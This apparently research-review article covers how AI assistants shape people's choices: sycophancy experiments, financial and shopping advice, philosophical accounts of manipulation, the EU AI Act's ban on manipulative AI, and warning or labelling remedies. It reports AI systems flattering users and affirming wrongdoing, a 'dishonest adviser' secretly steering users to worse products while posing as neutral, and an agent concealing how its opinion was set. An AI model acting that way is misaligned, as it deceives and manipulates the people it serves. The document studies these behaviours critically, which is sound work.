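Few specialists expected even the smaller figure. The researchers described the experiment to 249 economists, psychologists, computer scientists and others, and asked how a sycophantic chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these experts, 82.3% predicted that it would drive the choices further apart, and only 10.0% predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The researchers had just asked them how sycophantic they expected the chatbot to be, which may have drawn their attention to the danger of sycophancy.

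### Adding more sycophancy

The extra sentence in the instructions raised the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77%, and nearly all the convergence disappeared. The gap between the two groups was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chatbot, a difference that could easily be chance. The added sycophancy therefore did affect people. It cancelled the benefit of the conversation, though it didn't drive their choices further apart than they would have been without AI.

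The sycophantic chatbot did make people more confident that the right answer lay on their own side, and the gap in confidence between opposite-leaning groups grew by 0.12 standard deviations. A single decision isn't enough to show whether this matters, but people who feel more confident may be harder to persuade later.

Commercial assistants do not seem to be getting more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and found no upward trend since 2024. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments in its first reply, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as its more sycophantic version. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point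 scale. A difference that small after three minutes is weak evidence about what people would choose after months with an assistant that praises them.

### How a user can discount flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which the assistant has useful information but slants its advice towards the user's opinion. A user who expects this slant can correct for it and still learn from the advice.

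As an invented example, take two people dividing $1,000 between savings and shares. The bold one plans to put $800 in shares and the cautious one $200. The assistant's honest view is that $500 would suit either of them, but it shifts its advice $100 towards whatever the user already favours, so the bold investor hears $600 and the cautious one hears $400. Suppose each person removes the flattery they expect and then settles halfway between their own plan and what is left:

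final choice = ½ × own plan + ½ × advice with the expected flattery removed

If both expect $100 of flattery, both work out that the honest view is $500. The bold investor ends at $650 and the cautious one at $350, so the gap between them falls from $600 to $300. The table shows what happens when they expect the wrong amount.

| Flattery | Flattery expected | Advice heard | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
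| No assistant | – | – | $800 and $200 | $600 |
| $100 | $100 | $600 and $400 | $650 and $350 | $300 |
| $100 | None | $600 and $400 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $900 and $100 | $800 and $200 | $600 |

The last row resembles the result for the more sycophantic chatbot. People allow for the usual amount of flattery but get much more, so they end up where they would have been without advice. If they had known to expect $400, they would have recovered the honest figure and the gap would again have been $300.

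But the third row shows that the experiment doesn't prove people see through flattery. The two users in that row discount nothing and still converge, because even the flattering advice is less extreme than their own plans. The real chatbot gave people a fair number of reasons against the option they were leaning toward, which could have moderated their choices without any discounting.

The best evidence for discounting comes from comparing participants by how often they use AI. Among those who used it at least weekly, the gap narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the rest. Regular users may have learned how much praise to ignore. But they also found the experiment's chatbots considerably more useful and enjoyable, so they may just have paid more attention. Nobody asked participants how much flattery they expected, which would have been a more direct test.

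Other results don't fit the model well. In the study of warning labels mentioned earlier, labels changed how people saw a sycophantic assistant without reducing its influence, but warnings should help if people discount flattery once they know about it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations, opposing arguments had no more influence than supporting ones, even though an objection from a habitual flatterer might be expected to carry extra weight, as a rare bad review from a generous critic does. The model can fit this second result if users subtract a fixed amount, but people don't usually discount praise that way.

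### Learning, or moving towards the same suggestion

Two people's decisions can become more alike because both have learned something, or because the same adviser has nudged both towards its own preference. Conlon and Schwardmann publish a conversation that includes both kinds of influence. The participant had $3, could put any of it into a fund shared with two strangers, and was leaning towards putting in little. The chatbot worked out that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the person who gave it, which is useful information and a reason to give less. It also suggested a "middle-ground option" of 40% to 50%. The participant put in $1.61, or 54%.

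Seven of the thirty tasks had correct answers, and these offer the clearest test. On these tasks, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Convergence was also much stronger in conversations where the chatbot mentioned a number close to the right answer. So at least some of the convergence on these tasks looks like learning. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a push towards the middle would also reduce errors wherever the right answer lay there. The chatbot may also have given the right number more often to people who asked better questions.

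The other 23 tasks have no correct answer to compare choices with. People who leaned in opposite directions converged about as much on these tasks as on the objective ones (0.13 compared with 0.18, a difference that could be due to chance), which fits either explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people also became more certain they had made the best decision for themselves, as they should if they had learned something useful. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty on these tasks by more (0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.13) even though it gave people fewer facts, so feeling more certain is evidently a poor sign of being better informed.

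The gap between the groups also can't show whether a chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. If it persuaded both investors to put another $100 into shares, they would still be $600 apart, and the experiment would record no effect. The separate results for each group hint at such a push. In the financial tasks, people leaning towards the higher number came down by 0.17 standard deviations, while those leaning towards the lower one barely moved. In the moral tasks, the lower group moved up by 0.10 and the higher group stayed where it was. These differences are small and uncertain, and the researchers didn't set out to test them. A better test would compare the answers people reach with two different assistants, because if both groups had only learned the relevant facts, their answers should not depend on which assistant they used.

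Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that today's AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment". Their results support this for the tasks with correct answers. For the other tasks, they show that a sycophantic assistant doesn't necessarily push people to extremes, which is valuable because so many experts expected it to, but they don't show that anyone's judgment improved.

The researchers also did not measure whether people noticed the slant. Participants knew that the chatbots might differ in style, but not that one had been instructed to be more sycophantic. After each decision, they answered questions about their certainty, other people's choices, and how useful and enjoyable the chatbot had been, but not about whether its arguments had favoured one side. The discounting in the model could be a conscious correction or a habit people are unaware of, or, as the example shows, it may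 not have happened at all.

### Advice to spend less

An ordinary assistant can give different people different advice through sycophancy, but it can also give nearly everyone the same advice. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group was told the recent inflation rate. Another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. A third did both, and the fourth did neither. This design let the researchers vary people's expectations independently of the advice they got.

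Gorodnichenko and Heil were investigating why people who expect higher inflation change their behaviour so little. A household that expects prices to rise could buy a car now before it costs more, or cut back to prepare for bigger bills. The researchers suspected that many people do neither because they can't tell which is right for them.

Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. The advice changed how people's expectations affected both their planned and actual spending. But their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same.

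People don't need to understand advice for it to be good. Patients follow doctors' instructions without learning medicine, and these participants may have learned something about their own budgets that a question about economic concepts would miss. Still, someone who can't explain why rising prices call for spending less will have trouble recognising when the advice doesn't fit, for instance when their car is about to fail and will need replacing anyway. Widespread advice can also have effects that no user sees. A household that cuts back saves money, but if millions cut back in the same month, shops sell less and some people lose their jobs.

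On longer-term decisions, a shared tendency in AI advice looks more clearly helpful. For *AI Financial Advice*, researchers had a representative sample of people write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2 and simulated the lifetime outcomes of following its answers. The advice would move people closer to what standard economic theory recommends, including larger savings buffers, more diversified share funds and fewer shares as they age.

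The same study found that the model recommended different amounts of shares to men and women, a difference that users could hardly detect. Two-thirds of it arose because men and women wrote different requests, and a third came from gender labels. Blumberg (2026) reports in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* that women and people with less financial knowledge got recommendations that would leave them with less wealth. A woman reading her own answer would see sensible advice about saving for retirement. To discover the difference, she would need to see what the model told a man who had asked the same thing.

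### What investors and shoppers did next

Unlike simulated investors, real ones may not always follow the advice. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) used records from an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The records link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the investors' subsequent trades. Investors began using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger could compare changes among those who had started with changes among those who hadn't yet.

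Using the assistant raised investment in index funds, which spread money across many companies, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual shares. Investors who put their money in too few companies give up some of the return they could expect for the same risk. Using the assistant reduced this loss by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for investors with the least diversified portfolios, who gained most. This pattern would not have appeared if the assistant had only endorsed people's existing choices. But use of the assistant, including its timing, was not randomly assigned, so the users may have been people who had already decided to sort out their investments.

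Ordinary assistants also affect which products people look at. *Straight to the Product* links people's conversations with assistants to their later visits to twenty large online shops. Among shoppers who hadn't visited the shop in the past week, visits to the product the assistant had named rose from 0.02 to 2.07 per 100 answers within a day. Most answers led to no visit, but when people did look at a product page at the shop, 44% of the time they viewed a product named in their own answer, compared with 1.5% for a similar answer given to someone else.

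Some of these shoppers may have already had the product in mind and asked the assistant about it by name. Either way, 89% of the visits showed no sign of a link from the assistant, and many people reached the shop through a web search. The shop's records would show a search for a particular laptop, but not where the idea came from. The shoppers kept browsing after they arrived, so the assistant influenced where they started but didn't necessarily determine what they bought.

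### Sycophancy in a quarrel

Research on personal conflicts has found more worrying results. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how 11 leading models and humans responded to people's accounts of what they had done. One person, for example, asked whether it had been acceptable to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the accounts involved deception or breaking the law. A chart in The Decoder shows a wider gap, with humans approving in 39% of cases and the models' rates 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so the two figures may not cover the same questions.

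Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

This seems to contradict Conlon and Schwardmann because the two studies made different comparisons. As Conlon and Schwardmann point out, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with one designed not to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann mainly compared using an AI with not using one. The nearest equivalent in their experiment is the comparison between its two chatbots, and there the results agree, because the more sycophantic chatbot left people closer to their original leaning. The conflict experiments don't show whether the sycophantic AI made people less willing to apologise than they would have been without advice, and the less sycophantic AI may instead have made them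 more willing.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they were willing to do about a conflict, while most decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's study affected how much money participants or someone else received. In most of the thirty tasks, the chatbot also had all the relevant facts, so it could correct a miscalculation or mention a risk the user had overlooked. In a quarrel, it has only one person's account. The reason to apologise may be something the user left out, and discounting the chatbot's advice won't supply that missing information.

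A measure of convergence would also need to include both sides of a quarrel. If two friends fall out and each describes the argument to an assistant, both may hear that they behaved reasonably and wait for the other to apologise. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks offer only limited reassurance. Convergence on those tasks was 0.07 standard deviations, about half the average, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from either zero or the result for the other tasks. The researchers say that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities or relationships are at stake.

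## Overt control, hidden influence and the European Union's ban on manipulative AI

An assistant that tells both sides of a quarrel they behaved well has influenced them, but it isn't obvious that anyone has manipulated them. Experiments measure how much people are influenced, but they don't settle which kinds of influence are acceptable. Philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly without AI in mind. It has also been a legal question in the European Union since February 2025, when its ban on some kinds of manipulative AI took effect.

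### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) start from two ways of influencing a decision: changing the options, or changing how the person understands them. They imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can offer overtime pay, or argue that staying late will earn them more commission because customers shop later in summer. Both are persuasion, because she makes her case openly and the staff can still say no. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option.

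People who give in to a threat know why they did it. Manipulation doesn't change people's options, but it interferes with their understanding of why they choose as they do. Susser and colleagues define it as hidden influence, in which someone deliberately affects another person's beliefs, desires, emotions or behaviour without that person's awareness. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in how people decide, such as the habit of giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Tailoring the influence to one person's weaknesses makes it more effective, but Susser and colleagues consider only its hiddenness essential.

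Manipulation can involve true information and lead to a good outcome. Susser and colleagues give the example of a martini lover who has agreed that she shouldn't drink tonight. Her friends secretly arrange for her to see accurate articles about alcohol and weight gain, and she stays sober. The researchers call this manipulation because she doesn't know her friends planned it. If other friends wave martinis under her nose, they are tempting her but not manipulating her, because she can see what they are doing.

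Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the idea of the nudge, has objected that hiddenness is too hard to define. Few smokers could explain the psychology that makes a graphic warning on a cigarette packet work, yet the warning isn't hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually right, and smokers correctly assume that the warning is meant to discourage smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden. This test also works for the laptop buyer. She doesn't need to know how a language model ranks laptops, but she assumes that it ranks them for her benefit, and a secret commission makes that assumption false.

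### Manipulation in plain sight

Manipulation is often done openly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone. The parents know exactly what the teenager wants and how the nagging is supposed to get it. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open. Susser and colleagues answer that such tactics coerce people who can't resist them, while people who could have resisted acted on bad reasons. This answer preserves their definition, but it fits guilt trips poorly, since most of us would say that a guilt trip is neither a threat nor an argument.

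Noggle's article describes several rival accounts of manipulation. One treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unjustified emotion or a misplaced focus, as Iago does to Othello. Another treats it as pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. Noggle tries to cover both by treating manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake, including the mistake of giving in against their better judgment. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators don't care whether their methods show people real reasons to act. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work.

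These accounts lead to different conclusions about AI assistants. The Greenfields agent gave analysts sound reasons for a defensible option but didn't reveal that a coin flip had decided its opinion. If manipulation is hidden influence, this looks like a good example. If manipulation is trickery, the case for calling this manipulation is much weaker because the reasons were good, although hearing only one side may have led analysts to give them too much attention. Klenk's account also suggests that this wasn't manipulation, since the researchers insisted on honest arguments.

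Ordinary sycophancy raises a different problem, because a company may never have intended its assistant to flatter anyone. Susser and colleagues require intention, so they would not count accidental flattery as manipulation. Noggle describes an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whatever holds people's attention. It could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers say that such a system manipulates people only in a loose sense, while others attribute the manipulation to a careless designer. The second view seems more useful, because it gives designers a reason to test the system before releasing it.

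### Nudges, and nudges that adapt

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced nudges as a way to help people choose better. In their best-known example, a cafeteria manager puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake. A common defence of nudges is that some framing is unavoidable. The manager has to put something at the front, and a surgeon has to mention first either that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. If people will get a push in some direction anyway, it is hard to see what is wrong with deliberately choosing a helpful one.

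Noggle replies that passengers on a crowded subway train can't help bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, some laptop has to come first on a list, but this doesn't excuse choosing the one with the highest commission. The defence does show that nobody can reasonably demand an assistant that doesn't frame choices at all, so a complaint has to be about how the assistant chose its framing and whose interests that served.

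Susser and colleagues accept most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend, because people can see them and because they correct weaknesses instead of exploiting them. They are less sure about a message from the state of Minnesota telling residents that 90% of them pay their taxes. The figure was true, but readers may not have realised that the message was meant to make the other 10% conform.

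Software can rearrange itself for each customer, whereas a cafeteria counter looks the same to everyone. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows down every vehicle, including ambulances. The app suggests a route, tracks what the driver does and suggests another if the driver ignores it. It can adjust to this driver's behaviour and to patterns among all drivers, and it sends data back to the company for other uses. Yeung wrote about search engines and Facebook, but the description suits a conversation with an assistant even better, because every reply responds to what the user has just said.

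Yeung considers this kind of influence extremely powerful. The experiments on hidden-goal advisers give only weak support to the idea that tailoring it to individuals adds to its power, since Shen and colleagues' adviser moved people's beliefs only slightly more when it had their profiles. Yeung's point about scale is more convincing, because a company can change what millions of people see at once, while a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time.

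Yeung also does not think that consent solves the problem. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. Even someone who read them all would be agreeing to the use of their data, not to being misled. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the healthy food is at the front so that customers will choose it. The sign makes the nudge honest but probably less effective, because such tricks, as the philosopher Luc Bovens puts it, "work best in the dark".

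Warning people that an AI autocomplete was slanted did not detectably reduce its influence, and labels on sponsored eBooks reduced the chatbot's influence by little if at all. Disclosure can therefore make an influence honest without weakening it. This challenges Susser and colleagues' argument that once people know about an influence, they can weigh it like any other consideration. People who know an assistant is biased may still be unable to weigh its influence if they can't tell which of their thoughts came from it.

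### An order compared with a suggestion

In the earlier example, a company's purchasing system blocks every laptop but one. The company could instead give staff a shopping assistant that secretly favours that laptop.

| | Overt control | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to the options | Someone removes them or attaches a penalty | They all remain, though some may never come up |
| Whether the person can tell | Usually at once | Often not, even afterwards |
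| Resistance and complaint | People know what to object to, but defiance may cost them | Refusing is easy, but people see no reason to |
| Who appears responsible | Whoever gave the order | The person who chose |

Staff who resent the blocked laptops can complain to a manager or a union, and they will blame the company if the permitted one breaks. Those who took the assistant's advice have nothing to complain about and will probably blame themselves if the laptop breaks. Greenfields analysts who had to defend a recommendation to the board could blame themselves in the same way, since about half of them considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

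The distinction in the first row of the table is not always clear, because leaving an option off a short list can have much the same effect as removing it. A search tool could also delete products from its results without telling anyone, which would combine the lost options of overt control with the secrecy of hidden influence.

### Is hidden influence worse?

Hidden influence is arguably harder to stop than overt control. People who see an order they dislike can resist it, publicise it or leave, so overt control tends to provoke opposition. Hidden influence can continue for years without anyone objecting, and the usual warning signs may be missing, since most people who used the dishonest shopping advisers called them helpful.

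Overt control can be far more brutal than hidden influence. Someone threatened with a gun loses much more than someone steered into buying the wrong fitness tracker. Overt control also works on people with strong preferences, whereas hidden influence seems likely to work best on people who don't much mind either way. Susser and colleagues claim only that the two threaten people's self-government differently, not that coercion is the lesser evil.

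Some philosophers doubt that manipulation threatens autonomy much. Noggle's article describes Sarah Buss's argument that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Most philosophers also accept that manipulation is sometimes justified. Few would object to an interrogator who manipulated a terrorist into revealing where a bomb was. But manipulation isn't automatically acceptable just because it causes no harm, since people still argue about nudges designed to help.

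Hidden influence is harder to correct than overt control, though it isn't worse in general. When an assistant gives a clumsy order, complaints will usually reach someone who can withdraw it, but a harmful bias in a popular assistant could affect each user slightly for a long time before anyone measured it. Regulators therefore have a reason to look for hidden influence without waiting for complaints, even where the harm to each user is small. The European ban covers only part of this problem because it applies only where the harm is significant.

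### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lists the practices it bans outright. The first ban, in Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system only if the system meets every part of the definition.

Parliament and the EU's governments amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to this ban, but older commentary may be out of date on other points. The amendment added two bans, one on sexual images of people made without their consent and one on child sexual abuse material, which both apply from 2 December 2026.

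The main guide to the wording is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission says authorities should judge each case on its facts and read the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the Act's highest fines.

For the ban to apply, a system must use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. Subliminal techniques work below conscious perception, such as showing images too briefly to notice. The Commission's first proposal covered only these, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments from the European Parliament added the other two. Without that change, the ban would hardly apply to chatbots, since users can read everything a chatbot writes.

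The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires an intent to manipulate, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it applies even without one. These readings are hard to reconcile, and a court may have to choose between them. The Act's preamble mentions both techniques that people don't notice and ones that they notice but still can't resist, so European lawmakers did not adopt the view that manipulation must be hidden.

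**Objective or effect.** The system must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. Either is enough, so a company can't defend itself just by saying it never meant to distort anything. It is less clear whether the ban covers a failed attempt. The mention of an objective suggests that it does, but the text also requires the system to cause a decision.

The ban applies only if an AI system distorts people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, the distortion must also go beyond lawful persuasion. The law firm Wiggin says the line between lawful persuasion and manipulation depends partly on how transparent the system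 is. The Act's preamble adds that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

Proving what people would otherwise have done is difficult. In the invented laptop example, 80% of buyers chose laptop A when the assistant favoured it, compared with 60% when the assistant was neutral. If nobody reacted against the advice, the assistant changed the decisions of 20 of those 80 buyers:

chance that the lean changed a given buyer's decision = (80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%

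So each buyer would probably have bought laptop A anyway, even though the lean clearly changed what the group bought. The ban refers to distorting the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons", so a regulator may be able to rely on the group figures. But the text doesn't specify whether to compare the assistant with a neutral one or with no assistant, and that choice could decide a case.

Finally, the system must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider factors such as how severe it is and how many people it affects, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Act sets no threshold in euros. The Commission says the ban does not cover manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so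 this requirement probably excludes more cases than any other.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €700 million.

Each member state appoints its own authorities to enforce the rules, a system the Future of Privacy Forum describes as highly fragmented. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Letting anyone complain helps with hidden influence, because the people it affects are the least likely to notice it. A researcher who has tested an assistant with coin flips could complain on their behalf.

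Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission and British and Irish regulators have opened formal investigations into sexualised AI images, such as those made with X's chatbot Grok. These investigations concern a visible harm with identifiable victims, so they offer little guidance on how an authority would deal with biased advice.

### Three products under the ban

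The slanted autocomplete, the dishonest adviser and the Greenfields agent were research tools, and the Act exempts some research. The table gives one interpretation of how the ban would apply if companies sold similar products in Europe without disclosing that the products were biased, though a court might disagree.

| Requirement | Slanted autocomplete | Adviser scored on steering users to worse options | Agent arguing honestly for one defensible option |
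|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Unclear | Almost certainly | Unclear |
| Informed decision impaired | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |
| Significant harm | Hard to show | Depends on the decision | Depends on the consequences |

The autocomplete's suggestions are visible, so they are not subliminal, but hiding an instruction to promote one side of a debate looks purposefully manipulative. The ban is still hard to apply because it concerns decisions, and the experiments found a change in opinions. Someone who now opposes fracking a little more has not obviously decided anything. Sending a letter to a politician or casting a vote would count as a decision, but a regulator would have to show that the autocomplete caused it and that significant harm was likely to follow. That harm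 is hard to identify when voters reasonably disagree about the issue.

A company that designed the autocomplete to sway an election would face other rules, because the Act classes AI systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. This classification brings duties but not a ban, and the 2026 amendment delayed those duties until December 2027.

The dishonest adviser is a much clearer case. Under its instructions, it is rewarded when users pick a worse option and must seem neutral, so a regulator who obtained them would have written proof of the objective. The effect is also easier to prove. In the purchase experiment, 61.4% of decisions with the dishonest adviser were switches to an inferior product, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. By the same method as for the laptops, the dishonest instructions caused about 54% of those switches ((61.4 − 28.3) ÷ 61.4).

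The outcome of the case could then depend on what the adviser sells. Losing $130 on a bad fitness tracker is unlikely to count as significant harm, but an unsuitable weight-loss drug or pension could. The law is unclear about small losses spread over many people. If a million users each lose €20, the total is €20 million, though no one loses much. Arthur Cox's summary suggests that the number of people affected matters, but doesn't address whether numbers alone can make a trivial loss significant.

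A company that pushed bad fitness trackers would still be subject to consumer law, which the Commission stresses continues to apply. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading consumers into purchases and doesn't require significant harm. It is probably more useful than the ban on manipulative AI for most cases involving shopping assistants.

The company that wrote the hidden instructions might not have built the underlying model. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* argues that the ban covers more than the companies that develop AI systems. The Commission also expects chatbot makers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable manipulation. A model maker that ignored obvious signs of such instructions could therefore be held responsible too, although the amount of checking the Commission expects will vary by case.

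The ban is hardest to apply to the honest agent. It told the truth, gave real reasons and would have made the case for another option if asked, which sounds like lawful persuasion. A regulator could reply that the agent presented an assigned opinion as its own, which is a kind of deception, and that users who heard the case for only one option were not properly informed. But human consultants routinely make the case for only one option, and banning this would make most professional advice risky to give.

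Harm is also hard to establish when both options are defensible. If the agent's lean led a cooperative to close a good advisory programme, farmers might lose a lot of money, but another competent analyst might have recommended closing it too. The case would be stronger if the agent's maker sold a rival programme and had chosen the lean for that reason. Without such a motive, the agent would probably be legal, even though its lean determined most of the choices in the analysts' reports.

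## Attempts to restore scrutiny

The law would probably allow an assistant like the Greenfields agent, so designers and users are largely responsible for making sure someone questions its advice. Researchers have tried several remedies, from fuller warnings to enforced pauses. A remedy can change how much people trust an assistant, how aware they are of its influence, or what they choose, and it may change one of these without affecting the others.

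### Explaining what can go wrong

Most chatbots display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning would help people who ask chatbots about their health. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups, one of which saw only the standard warning. The other four worked through cards that each described a risk and gave an example of a bad reply to a health question. Two of these groups read about general risks of AI and two about risks specific to health. One group of each kind also read cards on how language models work, which explained, for example, that it is hard to trace where their statements come from.

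Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness, and filled in a survey. Trust in assistants for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the standard line and 2.73 with the cards (d = 0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work made no reliable difference.

Zhou and colleagues also hoped the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to rely on an assistant. Average confidence was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07, which rules out anything more than a trivial improvement.

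Participants' comments suggest why, since many wrote that people should verify important information but few said what they would verify or how. Zhou and colleagues point out that people who accept a warning about a general-purpose assistant still have to decide for each task whether to use the assistant, whereas a warning about smoking makes the next step clear.

Unchanged confidence isn't necessarily a failure, because a person who learns that an assistant's mistakes are hard to spot has good reason to feel less sure of themselves. Among people who saw only the standard line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards brought the least informed closer to the better informed in both trust and confidence, although the knowledge test had only two questions.

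Nobody in the study had to make a decision, so it can't show whether the cards would have changed one. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that gives some reason to doubt it. Warnings that AI is fallible lowered people's trust in the system but didn't reduce their reliance on particular misleading articles. The warnings about slanted autocomplete were no more effective. Lower trust can also do harm if the assistant's answer was better than what people use instead.

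### Labelling text as AI-generated

Lawmakers have proposed requiring labels on AI-generated content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read persuasive messages about public policies. The researchers told some of them that an AI had written the message, told others that a person had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

On average, the messages moved people's views of the policies by 9.74 percentage points. The labels had no significant effect on that shift, on how accurate people thought the message was, or on whether they intended to share it. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result. More likely, readers who find an argument convincing have little reason to drop it when they learn that a program wrote it.

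Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human. In another, people rated the source of advice as less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. The findings probably differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its position, and the 2025 study measured that change in opinion.

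Even a label that changes readers' beliefs may not make those beliefs more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which an AI label made people doubt true news headlines, including some written by humans. A reader who trusts every labelled headline less by the same amount is no better at telling which ones are false.

### Showing how well a text is supported

Zhang and colleagues propose telling readers how much evidence supports a text instead of who wrote it. They call their measure provenance density. Software splits the text into factual claims and searches the web for each one, giving more credit to reputable sources and to pages that closely match the claim. It also has the language model answer the same question five times. Five answers make ten pairs, and the score falls if some of them conflict:

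score = share of pairs without a contradiction × strength of the evidence

The strength of the evidence runs from 0 to 1. If three of the ten pairs conflict, even very strong evidence gives a score of at most 0.7.

To test the display, the researchers asked 81 people to rate three short texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The texts were about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others were fluent but made up, such as a history of silk under a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each person saw one text on its own, one under a banner labeling it AI-generated, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been confirmed.

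| Display | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.28 (silk, matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk, matcha) | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 (matcha) | 8.08 (silk, quantum computing) | +4.15 |

The panel made a big difference, but the researchers had set it to be always right instead of showing participants the software's real scores. The experiment therefore shows that people believe such a panel, and they might have believed it just as readily if it had wrongly shown the Hua Dynasty as real. One participant recalled that a passage had come with a measurement of verified claims and said, "I was more inclined to believe that".

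The real score is much less useful. In a separate check of 200 AI answers, it ranked a sound answer above a fabricated one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The web evidence alone did slightly worse than guessing, at 47%, because many pages repeat popular misconceptions. Comparing the five answers did best, at 60%. The process took an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, depending on the type of question. Zhang and colleagues accept that their experiment shows the most the panel could achieve. A panel that was often wrong could leave people worse off than no panel, because they would trust it and stop reading critically.

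In the first row of the table, people rated the plain false texts slightly higher than the plain true one, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Zhang and colleagues conclude that without a signal, people in their study could not tell truth from fluent fabrication. But the p-value doesn't show that people rate both kinds of text alike. It means that if they did, a gap at least this large would appear 43% of the time. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from 1.7 points in favour of the false texts to 0.7 in favour of the true one.

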